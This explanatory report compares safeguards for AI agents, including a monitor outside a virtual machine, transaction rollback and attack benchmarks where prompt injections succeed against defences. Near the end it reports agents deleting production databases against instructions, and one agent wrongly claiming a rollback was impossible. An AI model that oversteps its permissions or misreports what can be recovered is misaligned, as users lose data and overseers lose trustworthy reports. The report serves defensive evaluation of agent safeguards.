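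In 45 risky workflows, Cordon stopped every violation before it took effect. Imitations of existing defences stopped 14, and an unprotected agent committed all 45. Chen and colleagues built the workflows around risks that only become visible across several steps, which are the kind Cordon checks for, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of risk. Cordon also depends on tracing information through a language model, which can rewrite a secret so thoroughly that no software recognises it. *Kairos* describes precise tracing of this kind as an unsolved problem.

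Cordon's results on restoring files are easier to interpret. After each of 15 deliberately failed tasks, it removed all the unwanted changes, and the agent could resume its work. A standard restore command in Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of code, typically left 73 differences behind because it ignores files that Git doesn't track, and the agent couldn't resume any of the 15 tasks. A restore command can therefore be incomplete even for files on one's own computer.

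*Kairos* covers actions that Atomix and Cordon could miss. The agent runs inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer), and a monitor outside it checks the agent's actions. Actions from tool calls and from scripts the agent writes all have to cross the virtual machine's boundary. The monitor first refuses any action that an explicit rule forbids. It then releases an action if the values that control it, such as the recipient, come from a trusted source and the destination is allowed to receive the data. A model or a person decides the remaining cases, but neither can allow an action that the rules forbid.

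In the AgentDojo tests without attacks, the rules alone released 83% of actions, and the model wrongly refused only one of the rest. Holding actions back did more harm on open-ended tasks under attack, where agents that had to continue past one held action kept 90% of their usual success rate, and those that had to continue past two or more kept 62%. An agent may build several steps on an action that the monitor later refuses. The monitor can discard those steps but cannot remove them from the agent's memory, so it has to notify the agent that the action never happened.

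When attackers could revise their injections over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document. These benchmarks used simulated tools, so they tested the rules and the judge but not the virtual machine's boundary.

ACID-Agent relies most heavily on models. ACID stands for atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability, four properties of database transactions. Sun and colleagues redefine consistency to mean that the result satisfies the task and agrees with the evidence. Their agent repeatedly explores the data, runs code and checks the outcome. A small model estimates how likely the code is with and without the evidence from the exploration. If the evidence makes little difference, the system treats the code as poorly supported and tries again. Execution errors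 and a critical review by a language model can also trigger a retry. The system keeps failed attempts out of the agent's memory and workspace.

ACID-Agent scored 74.6% on 104 data-analysis tasks, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code, a general coding agent, using the same model. With a stronger model, the gap shrank to 3.2 percentage points. Keeping failures out of the workspace seems to matter, because the score on one group of tasks fell from 90.0% to 78.3% without this protection. But a score of about 75% is far from a guarantee that committed results satisfy the task.

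For the buyer, the most important design choice is what a judging model is allowed to do. Atomix's final check can only stop a transaction, so a model in that position might block good payments but cannot release one that the other rules would refuse. In *Kairos*, the model can release actions that the rules would not have approved, which lets agents finish more tasks but makes the model's errors more dangerous. A buyer could use Atomix's arrangement for payments and the one in *Kairos* for meeting invitations.

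### When an agent says that recovery is impossible

An agent's statements about what it can restore are unreliable. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. According to Lemkin, the agent then wrote that a rollback could not bring the data back. The claim was plausible, but the agent had not tested it. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked because the platform had kept what it needed to restore the data.

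The opposite error would be worse, because a user who wrongly believes that a backup exists may allow a deletion. A backup can also be lost along with the original. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 Cursor, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. It did so with a single call to the company's cloud provider, which took nine seconds, and afterwards wrote the confession quoted in the title. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said that customers lost reservations and that some could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars.

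Holding the call back would have helped in both cases, provided the agent had no other way to reach the database. In one of Cordon's tests, an agent ran a clean-up command that would have deleted many files inside a folder it was allowed to use. Cordon held the deletions and discarded them because they exceeded a limit. The buyer could set a similar limit for its invoice records. It should also keep a backup that the agent's credentials cannot delete, and practise restoring it.
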